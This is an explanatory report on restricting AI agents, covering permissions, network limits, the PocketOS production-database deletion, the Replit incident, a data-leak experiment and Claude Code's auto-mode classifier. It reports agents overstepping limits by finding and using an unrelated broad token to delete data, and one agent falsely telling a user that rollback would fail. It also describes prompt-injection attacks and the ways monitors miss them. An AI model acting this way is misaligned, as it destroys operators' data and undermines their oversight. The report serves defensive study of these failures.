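# Guardrails on deployed AI agents

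## What an agent can do and where it can be restricted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools and reading the results as it goes. While a chatbot answers with text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and signs in to services on its own, using passwords or access tokens (strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password). A computer-use agent operates a whole computer through the command line, the files, the browser or the screen. Guardrails are the restrictions that people put on agents. Some check each action before it takes effect, and others limit what the agent's account, machine and network connection allow, whatever the agent tries.

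Most of what agents do is harmless, and much of it is programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool actions sampled from the company's customer traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the actions with limited context.

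### From a request to a change on a machine

The model at the centre of an agent can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the model's requests and applies the rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the work, or a request for a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command, reading a file or opening a page. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

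Suppose a user asks an agent to correct the opening hours on a shop's website. The model requests a list of the site's files, then the text of the contact page, then an edit, then a restart of the web server. The new page is public before the user reads that the hours are correct, so a check on that final message would come too late. Bolin points out that an agent's output includes the changes it makes on the machine. An output-side restriction therefore has to act on the tool call, after the model requests it and before it takes effect.

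Whatever an agent reads goes into its prompt alongside the user's instructions, and the model may follow it as another instruction. Text that steers an agent away from its user's instructions in this way is called a prompt injection. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an agent that searches an inbox and finds an email instructing it to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Agents can't be barred from following all outside instructions, because they need some of them. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool's documentation is also outside text, and the agent has to learn from it how to use the tool.

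The harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach. A harness alone does not isolate anything, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains, so isolation has to come from the machine and the controls around it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes an agent that starts out able to run any command the user could run in the terminal. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has, so an agent running under an administrator's account could do as much damage as the administrator could.

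### A web server with customer records on it

An agent might maintain a company's web server by editing the site's pages and restarting the services that keep the site running. The server also holds customer records, with names, addresses and past orders. Neither task requires the agent to read these records, and the agent must not move any files off the server.

Deploying fixes to live web applications is fairly ordinary work. It appeared among the higher-risk uses in Anthropic's sample, but its average risk score was only 3.6 out of 10. The stakes come from the agent's access to the server. *How to Protect Your Web Server from Attacks*, a notice from the American standards agency NIST, warns that intruders on a web server may change the site or get at sensitive personal information. An agent with an administrator's account can already do both.

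Exfiltration is moving data to a place where its owner does not want it. To exfiltrate customer records, an agent must read them and then send or publish them. An administrator can deny the agent's account access to the records or remove its means of sending and publishing them, and either restriction is enough to keep the records where they are. OpenAI recommends limiting both steps, and gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A person who approves each reply controls only that channel. The agent has already read the records by then, and might still disclose them through another permitted channel.

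An administrator could stop many machines from sending anything out by cutting off their network access, but a web server has to answer outsiders. Visitors open connections to the server and it replies. It seldom needs to open connections of its own, so the administrator can restrict those separately. MITRE's *Filter Network Traffic*, an entry in a widely used American catalogue of attacks and defences, recommends that critical servers, especially public-facing ones, open outbound web connections only to approved destinations. A list of permitted destinations, commands or files, with everything else refused, is called an allowlist. Traffic leaving a machine or network is called egress. NCSC Ireland's *Ingress & Egress Filtering* describes refusal by default as best practice for firewalls, the devices or programs that filter traffic.

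An allowlist for outgoing connections does not prevent every leak. The agent's job is to change public pages, which the server sends to visitors as ordinary replies. The allowlist does not control what those pages contain, so the limit on what the agent can read has to keep private data off them. Data can also leave through the model. Unless the model runs on the company's own hardware, whatever the agent reads may be sent to the model's provider in the next prompt. If the harness runs on the server, the allowlist has to include the provider's address, so a customer record may leave the company's systems just because the agent read it.

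### Seven places to put a restriction

Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin reduce permission systems for agents to two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? Permission-based restrictions determine what the agent can touch by controlling its account, credentials, files and network connection. Output-side restrictions determine whether a particular action goes ahead. The table lists restrictions in order, from the instructions the model receives to the repairs made after an action. A fixed restriction gives the same request the same answer every time, while a probabilistic one is right only some of the time.

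| Restriction | How it works | On the web server | Type | Fixed or probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The prompt tells the model what to do and what to leave alone. | The instructions forbid copying customer records. | Neither; they act on the model before it requests anything | Probabilistic |
| A person's approval | The harness waits until a person accepts or refuses a tool call. | An administrator confirms each restart. | Output-side | Probabilistic, since people misjudge |
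| Automatic check | Software accepts or refuses a tool call before it takes effect. | The check refuses an upload of customer data. | Output-side | Fixed if it applies a set rule, probabilistic if a model judges |
| Scope of credentials | A password or token opens only certain services and functions. | The agent's token restarts the web service but does not open the customer database. | Permission-based | Fixed |
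| File limits | The operating system lets an account read or change only certain folders. | The agent can edit the pages and cannot open the records. | Permission-based | Fixed |
| Network limits | A firewall blocks all connections except permitted ones. | The server answers visitors and opens connections only to approved addresses. | Permission-based | Fixed |
| Backups | A stored copy lets someone undo a change. | An administrator restores last night's pages after a bad edit. | Neither; they act afterwards | Fixed, for whatever the copy contains |

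Of the restrictions in the table, written instructions take the least effort to add and are the weakest. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in Claude Code shape what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces separate rules that allow a tool, deny it or require a person's confirmation. OpenAI writes in its guide that "instructions alone are a weak defense."

Fixed rules can also be enforced at different levels. In Claude Code, the harness evaluates some rules before a tool runs, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces file limits on a command and every program it starts (University of Vermont, 2026). The kernel's limits hold without anyone having to predict what the command will do. A sandbox is an environment that the operating system or a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) closes off from everything outside.

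The guiding rule for the permission-based rows is least privilege, which means that a program gets only the access its current task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an organisation that ignores this rule. The organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent had been able to write only to the software it was patching, it could not have changed the logs.

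Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation. Christodorescu and colleagues consider an agent whose user asks it to comment on one entry in a project tracker, and then to summarise the entry. The agent needs write access to a single text box for the comment and no write access for the summary. No developer wrote either policy in advance, and software that works out a policy from the conversation has to do so while the conversation also contains text from outsiders. The same problem arises with the web server when somebody asks the agent why one customer's order page shows the wrong address, because that task requires a customer record.

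Permissions also allow bad uses of the access they grant. OpenAI imagines an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to pay for the renewal. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. On the web server, an agent that can correct a price within its file limit can also enter a wrong one. Catching such misuse requires checking the action itself, which is the main reason to keep output-side restrictions even where permissions are tight.

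Some of the damage from actions that get past an agent's restrictions can be repaired. *Guidelines on Securing Public Web Servers* (Tracy, Jansen and colleagues, 2007) recommended backing up data and operating system files long before agents existed. Undo functions vary in what they cover. Claude Code's snapshots, for example, restore edited files but do not reverse actions on databases or other remote systems. No backup can reverse a disclosure of information. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve an action first if an error would have serious consequences. Their examples include network egress and the deletion of critical records.

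### Where unwanted actions come from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the security risks of agents by source. The first is user misuse, in which the user directs the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. On the web server, for example, an employee might request the customer list to take to a competitor. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. It might copy real records to an outside service to have realistic data for a test. The third is external attackers, who work through the tools, files or network connections that the agent uses, including by prompt injection. A visitor might leave a comment on the site with instructions for any agent that reads it.

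Model misbehaviour rarely appears malicious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes honest mistakes, such as when an agent assumes a shared resource is a test copy, from overeager actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised to finish its task. In one case from the company's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Better models do not necessarily reduce this risk. Anthropic found that they misread situations less often but are also better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions.

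A fixed limit works the same way against the dishonest employee, the overeager model and the planted comment. When the agent's account tries to open the folder of customer records, the operating system compares the account with the folder's permissions and refuses, whatever the reason for the request. Anthropic notes that if credentials never enter the sandbox, nobody can exfiltrate them from it, whatever the cause of the attempt. A check that judges intent works less well, because a harmful instruction that the user typed looks just like authorisation.

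However, the limit works only if whoever it restricts cannot remove it. An employee who can change the folder's permissions can remove the limit, and so can an agent with the same rights, which is why the six agencies would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

### How often a check is wrong

Suppose the agent on the web server requests 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 harmless. An automatic check lets 2 of the dangerous ones through and blocks 9 of the harmless ones. Its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions it lets through, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions it blocks, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Lowering one rate usually raises the other, so a stricter setting might let only 1 dangerous action through but block 18 harmless ones.

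Dangerous actions are rare in real traffic, so even a low false-positive rate matters. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a false-positive rate of 1% blocks about 100 harmless actions, ten times the number of dangerous ones. OpenAI warns that cumbersome controls push users toward less governed alternatives.

False negatives matter most when an attacker can keep trying. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a check which correctly refuses access 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that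 adapted to the model's responses, an increase of at least fiftyfold. Independent attempts would have reached 9.5%, so presumably many of them failed for the same reasons.

A limit on which files an agent can open applies the same rule to every request. If an administrator mistakenly allows access to a file, the agent can open it every time. OpenAI therefore advises companies to test each control at the boundary it protects, using both normal work and realistic failures, and to record what the agent attempted and what actually happened.

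## PocketOS and the database deleted with an over-broad token

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle records for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live production database with a single request to Railway, its hosting provider. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No one had attacked PocketOS or asked for the deletion. It was an overeager action, and it succeeded because the agent had found an access token that allowed far more than its owner knew.

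### From a staging task to a lost database

The founder, Jer Crane, gave his account on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, which holds a database's files. That required a token, so the agent looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach a site. It also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send requests to the company, including deleting production volumes. Railway's servers accepted the token and deleted the volume in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

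When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This account fits the events, but it is weak evidence about the cause, because a model's explanation after the fact is newly generated text rather than a record of what produced the action.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Cursor Railway's code editor, though the two companies are separate. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes that he created the token. The account from Railway, the host, is consistent with this. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* places the token on the customer's machine, with access to everything in the account. The token therefore belonged to PocketOS, though Railway had issued it, and the agent obtained it without anyone providing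 it.

The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway stored them with the volume. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails while people were arriving to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

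Railway restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team did so 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Besides its ordinary backups, Railway keeps disaster backups at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

Other customers could not count on such a rescue. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, someone else who had lost a volume asked for help on Railway's support forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee answered that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery window applied only to the dashboard, the website where people manage their projects by hand. Railway therefore knew that its API lacked the protection its website had. It restored PocketOS's data after Crane had gone public,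 using a copy it kept for a different kind of emergency.

### Which restrictions were in place

Most of the restrictions that could have prevented the deletion existed somewhere in the products involved. The table covers the same seven places as the earlier table.

| Restriction | At PocketOS | State |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Standing rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. | Written only |
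| A person's approval | Railway's API required none. Cursor recommended it for privileged operations. | Absent at Railway; at Cursor, nothing stopped the call |
| Automatic check | Cursor's documentation described guardrails against destructive tool calls. | Advertised, without effect here |
| Scope of credentials | Railway offered narrower tokens. This one covered the whole account. | Available, not used |
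| File limits | The agent could open an unrelated file that contained a token. | Absent for that file |
| Network limits | Cursor's sandbox offered lists of permitted destinations. | Available; use unknown |
| Backups | Railway kept one set with the volume and another off-site. | Present; the off-site set saved the data |

The written rule was weaker than it first appears, because the passage that the agent later quoted prohibits destructive git commands, which alter a project's version history, but does not mention databases. A sensible reader would apply the rule to databases as well, but the agent did so only after the deletion.

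The network row is the hardest to settle because Crane does not say which Cursor settings PocketOS used. Cursor had added lists of permitted destinations to its sandbox in February 2026, and Railway is not on the default list in its current documentation, *Run Modes*. A command confined to those defaults could not have reached Railway's API. But Cursor also has a mode that runs every tool call without a sandbox or a check.

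Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would not achieve this because an agent can do it too. His other suggestion, approval through a separate channel such as a text message, would work as long as the agent has no access to that channel.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

The rules against destructive commands were in the agent's prompt, and Railway's servers never received them. The servers received a request with a token attached and checked the token's permissions, which allowed the deletion. Abdelwahab points out that deployment scripts have always worked this way: a program proves its identity and requests an operation, and the operation runs.

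At that point, only a limit in the token or the API could have stopped the deletion, whatever the prompt contained. Crane calls the rules in a system prompt "advisory, not enforcing" and wants enforcement built into the token and the API.

An earlier, similar case occurred in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a freeze in which he had told it to change nothing. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function would not work, but he used it and recovered the data. Replit then began to separate development databases from production ones automatically.

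Two accidents are little evidence of how often written rules fail. In their August 2026 study *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues counted failures in an experiment about disclosure. They gave a model a harmless task, drafting the background to a product offer, along with an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The model was allowed to read these four details but not to pass them on. In most sessions, the prompt also contained a memo from an untrusted source saying that the review required them. The researchers counted a leak if at least one of the four details appeared in the arguments of the tool call, which the model fills in before the harness sends the call anywhere.

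The experiment combined six levels of pressure with four levels of written policy. The pressure ranged from empty profile fields with no memo to a supposed compliance manager who overrode other instructions. Each of five models went through all 24 combinations once, for 120 sessions. Two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V4-Flash and V4-Pro) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5).

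| Policy in the prompt | Leaks, all models | DeepSeek models | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Use as little personal data as possible | 18 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send these four details | 14 of 30 | 5 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| Do not send them for this purpose and destination, whatever a memo says | 8 of 30 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

Stricter wording reduced leaks from 66.7% of sessions to 26.7%. All of that reduction came from the DeepSeek models. The Claude models leaked in 8 of 18 sessions with no policy and in 8 of 18 with the strictest one. Across the three levels with a stated policy, models leaked in 40 of 90 sessions (44.4%, 95% confidence interval 34.6% to 54.7%). When a model leaked, it usually copied most of the profile, averaging 3.25 of the four details.

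A company that tests its instructions on one model and then switches to another could therefore lose the protection even if the instructions stay the same. Reading the model's explanations would not reliably reveal the loss. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and the accompanying text never contained the wording about exceptions that the researchers searched for.

The experiment was too limited for its percentages to generalize far. It used one task, one session for each combination and invented people, and it sent nothing to an outside recipient. The policy, the memo and the customer's details were all in one prompt, with labels marking which parts to trust. Haiku's low rate, 5 leaks in 24 sessions, also makes it look better than it should, because the software could extract a usable tool call from only 14 of its responses and counted the rest as free of leaks. The experiment does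 show that a model can put data into a tool call even when its prompt clearly prohibits doing so.

A narrower token would not have helped here, because the model had a good reason to see the customer's details and was allowed to use the tool. The same could happen on the web server if an agent looks up an order to fix a faulty page, then reports the fault to a software supplier whose form asks for the customer's name and address. Dong and colleagues propose a monitor that compares the contents of each call with a record of which data may go where. In a small test on replayed calls, the monitor blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed the three authorised ones, but it needs complete labels on the data and cannot recognise a paraphrase.

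### Narrowing a credential

PocketOS needed a token that could change domains and do nothing else. Crane writes that Railway had no such token and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Both are partly right. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, lists account tokens, workspace tokens for a single team's projects, and project tokens for a single environment within a project. These differ in where they work, but none is described as read-only or restricted to particular operations. Only OAuth, which lets a user approve specific permissions for an outside application, offers finer control.

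Railway's servers would have refused to let a staging-only token delete a production volume. But Crane made his token to manage custom domains, which presumably belonged to the production site, so the narrowest token available for that job would have been a production one. According to the documentation, that token could probably have deleted the production database as well. Preventing this would have required a token restricted to managing domains, which Railway did not offer.

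Read-only access is a good starting point for an agent because much of its work is finding out what is wrong. With a read-only token, the PocketOS agent could have examined the mismatch and reported it. After hearing what the repair was, a person could have supplied a second token for it.

Credentials that people forget about can do less damage if they expire quickly. The agent found a long-lived token on a disk, where a thief could have used it just as easily. Railway's newer connection for agents issues short-lived tokens after the user signs in through a browser and selects the projects the agent may reach, so no token has to be stored in a file. The connection also limits the agent to a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing.

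Another approach is to withhold dangerous tools from an agent until it needs them. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, give the example of an agent summarising an email, which does not need tools to send, forward or delete one. Under their method, a high-risk tool becomes available only if the task requires it and a trusted step, such as the user's confirmation, has recorded an authorisation. In their benchmark, this prevented planted instructions from triggering the hidden tools, and the protection held in tests with seven commercially hosted models. It failed when the planted text could forge the authorisation. The method also assumes that an agent can act only through the tools on its list. An agent with a command line can send almost any request, so hiding a deletion tool from the PocketOS agent would have achieved little while it had access to a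 powerful token.

Two rules in the 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners apply to the PocketOS deletion. Agents should have only the access they need (least privilege), and a person should approve before an agent deletes critical records. The guidance also bans agents from modifying their own privileges, but that rule applies less clearly because the PocketOS agent changed no permission setting. It gained new privileges by picking up a token, which a company that monitors only permission changes would have missed.

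### Undo, backups and later changes

Citing the PocketOS deletion, Railway first made volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, describes the change. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens.

Two days is enough time to recover a deleted volume if somebody notices. PocketOS noticed at once, but at a less busy company, a deletion on a Friday afternoon could become final before anyone returned to work. The window applies only to deleted volumes, not wiped ones, and customers have to switch on ordinary backups themselves, according to a reply to the customer muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. Another customer, who had erased data inside a database, asked for the same help PocketOS had received. The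 reply in that thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, was that the two cases were very different because Railway's safeguards apply to the volume as a whole.

Railway's current *Backups* documentation still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A backup doesn't protect against a credential that can delete both it and the original, so a company in PocketOS's position needs a copy somewhere else, under an account that the agent's tokens cannot access.

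Cursor also changed its product, though it has not presented the changes as a response to PocketOS. On 29 May it introduced Auto-review, in which a second model judges tool calls that no list or sandbox already covers, much like the classifier in Claude Code. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and Cursor warns that it can wrongly allow or wrongly block an action. In October the company added a setting, off by default, that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the project's folder. That setting could have kept the agent from reading the token if the file containing it was outside the folder, but Crane does not say where the file was.

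### Who does the narrowing

Setting up narrow credentials takes work, and the people who would do it are often busy with other things. Three months before the deletion, Railway (2026) described how customers who connected an outside platform had to create a token with the right scope, copy it across and "hope they didn't mess up the permissions". A small firm that uses a dozen services has to repeat this for each one, replace the tokens when they expire, and revise them when the agent's task changes. If a token is too narrow, the agent stops partway through its task, a problem that Boundary-Bench measures.

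Some controls are also unavailable to any customer, or available only to larger ones. Railway still documents no token limited to a single operation. In August 2026 it introduced groups that limit which projects each team member can see, but only customers on certain plans with committed spending can use them, according to Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026). Cursor likewise reserves its team-wide policy on reading files for enterprise customers. Such terms tend to exclude companies like PocketOS, which Crane describes as a small business serving other small businesses.

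This is a good reason not to leave all the protection to customers. The 48-hour delay protects every Railway customer who deletes a volume, including those who have never read about tokens, and a token page that defaulted to the narrowest option would also help them. Until services offer that, a customer with only a broad token can keep it off any machine where an agent runs. At PocketOS, a person would then have had to change the domains by hand.

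## Claude Code's approvals, first by the user and then by a classifier

After losing his database, Crane wanted services to get a person's confirmation before deleting anything. Claude Code already asked users for confirmation on their own machines, and until August 2026 it did so by default before running a command or changing a file. New interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, approves or refuses actions in the user's place. Anthropic justifies the switch by how people used the approval prompts, and its evidence on that point is strong. The evidence on the classifier is more mixed, because its error rate depends heavily on how precisely the user has said what the agent may do.

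### What users did with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), up from the 93% the company reported in March. A high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. If one request in a hundred should be refused, a perfectly careful user approves 99%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read a plan more closely than the dozens or hundreds of individual requests they get in a day. The comparison is imperfect, since some plans are presumably rejected over taste rather than danger. Anthropic says that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying attention to what they are approving, a problem it calls approval fatigue.

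Many users had also set up Claude Code to prompt them less often. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python and can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so using a classifier in those sessions would add a check where there was none.

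### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

To find out how often people catch a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

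The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the testers and auto mode disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either the user or auto mode had been enough to stop a command, 943 would have been stopped, only 6 more than with auto mode alone. A person clicking through prompts like these adds very little as a second check.

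The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If it did not, the testers who had reached 50 prompts by then may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also does not explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

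It is unclear how far this carries over to developers working on their own systems. The testers had nothing to lose in a borrowed environment, while a developer might read a command twice if it touched her own production database. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than a developer working alone at the end of the day. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is larger.

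It also used obviously dangerous commands. The deletion at PocketOS looked like a repair to a test environment, at least to the agent, and both people and classifiers would probably find such a request harder to recognise as dangerous. The comparison also counts only missed dangers. A classifier that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without the false-positive rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

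### How auto mode reaches a decision

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode in March 2026 as a compromise between constant prompts and no checks. Anthropic describes three tiers of tool calls, and most calls never reach the classifier. The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading or searching files, and whatever the user has approved in advance. These calls run immediately. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run immediately because the user can review them later in the project's version history. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the starting of subagents (further agents that take over part of the work). An agent on the web server could therefore read the contact page and correct the opening hours without a check,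 if the site's files were in its project folder. Restarting the web service or uploading anything would need the classifier's approval.

Users' broad allow-rules would have let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier. The harness therefore suspends those rules in auto mode and restores them when the user leaves it. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a specific test command, stay in force.

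The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only "block" or "allow" and is instructed to block when in doubt. Allowed actions run, but if the filter blocks one, the same model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that look suspicious.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs or changing shared infrastructure. The classifier is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent gets a login error and starts searching configuration files for other access tokens, a search that auto mode is meant to block. The PocketOS deletion began in roughly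 the same way.

In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of tool calls, because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. If a page persuades the agent to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier receives that tool call, which the user did not ask for, without the page that prompted it.

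When Anthropic tested the classifier with the explanations and results included, it did worse on overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that the user had plainly requested. The chosen design also has a drawback, because when the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

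A separate probe scans the results of tool calls. If it finds something that looks like a planted instruction, it adds a warning before the agent reads them. To succeed, an attack has to get past the probe, mislead the agent, and then produce an action that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted.

### Refusals and data leaving the machine

When the classifier blocks a tool call, the agent receives the refusal as the call's result, with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't end the task. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approvals again. Anthropic intended this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something its user would not want.

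In March, an unattended session ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the refused action still does not run, but the agent now keeps working. This change removes a safeguard from sessions in which nobody is there to notice a pattern of refusals.

Anthropic has since tightened the rules on data leaving the user's environment. In one internal case, an upload to a company drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and left the user to decide what to do next. By default, the classifier treats everything as outside except the project folder and the remote repositories already connected to it. An organisation can add its own storage and services to this trusted list. Before code goes to a repository, the classifier also checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted,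 because an upload that is routine in one repository may be a leak in another.

The August version also distinguishes two kinds of refusal. A user can lift an ordinary refusal by naming the exact action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite a branch's shared history, while "clean up the repo" does not. Nothing the user types can lift a hard denial, which by default applies to sending sensitive data to an outside destination. An employee who wanted the web server's agent to send the customer list to a private account would have to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

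"Hard" describes what happens once a rule matches. A model still decides whether it matches and can be wrong, as it can about limits that a user states in conversation. The classifier treats "don't push" as a reason to block a push, but Claude Code condenses long conversations, and the limit is lost if that message drops out. For actions that must never run, Anthropic refers users to deny rules, which the harness applies before the classifier runs.

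### How often the classifier was wrong in March

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before the launch. The first was 10,000 tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts at exfiltration, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
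|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If 10 of 10,000 calls are overeager, a miss rate of 17% lets about 2 of them pass. The classifier also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40, so about 8 of its 48 blocks are correct. The fast filter alone would let through fewer than 1 overeager call on average, but it would block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets through about one more overeager call and avoids about 800 false alarms.

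Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the payroll company Gusto contained a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but if overeager actions are as rare as in the example, five out of six refusals block harmless actions, so a count of refusals can't show that the classifier is useful.

The 17% is also a rough figure, based on about 9 misses out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but mistook something the user said for consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to have its history overwritten. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

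Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for users who had been running the agent with checks off. It acknowledged that the mode was arguably a step back for those who read every request carefully, and "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure."

### Production sessions and commissioned attacks

Anthropic ran or paid for most of the further tests used to justify making auto mode the default. One test used real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Claude Code took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

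However, users chose the mode themselves, and they may well choose manual approval for riskier work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends. Manual sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if both kinds of review were equally good, because more of them would involve systems where such accidents are possible. The gap is consistent with the experiment on testers, but I would expect it to be smaller if the modes were assigned at random.

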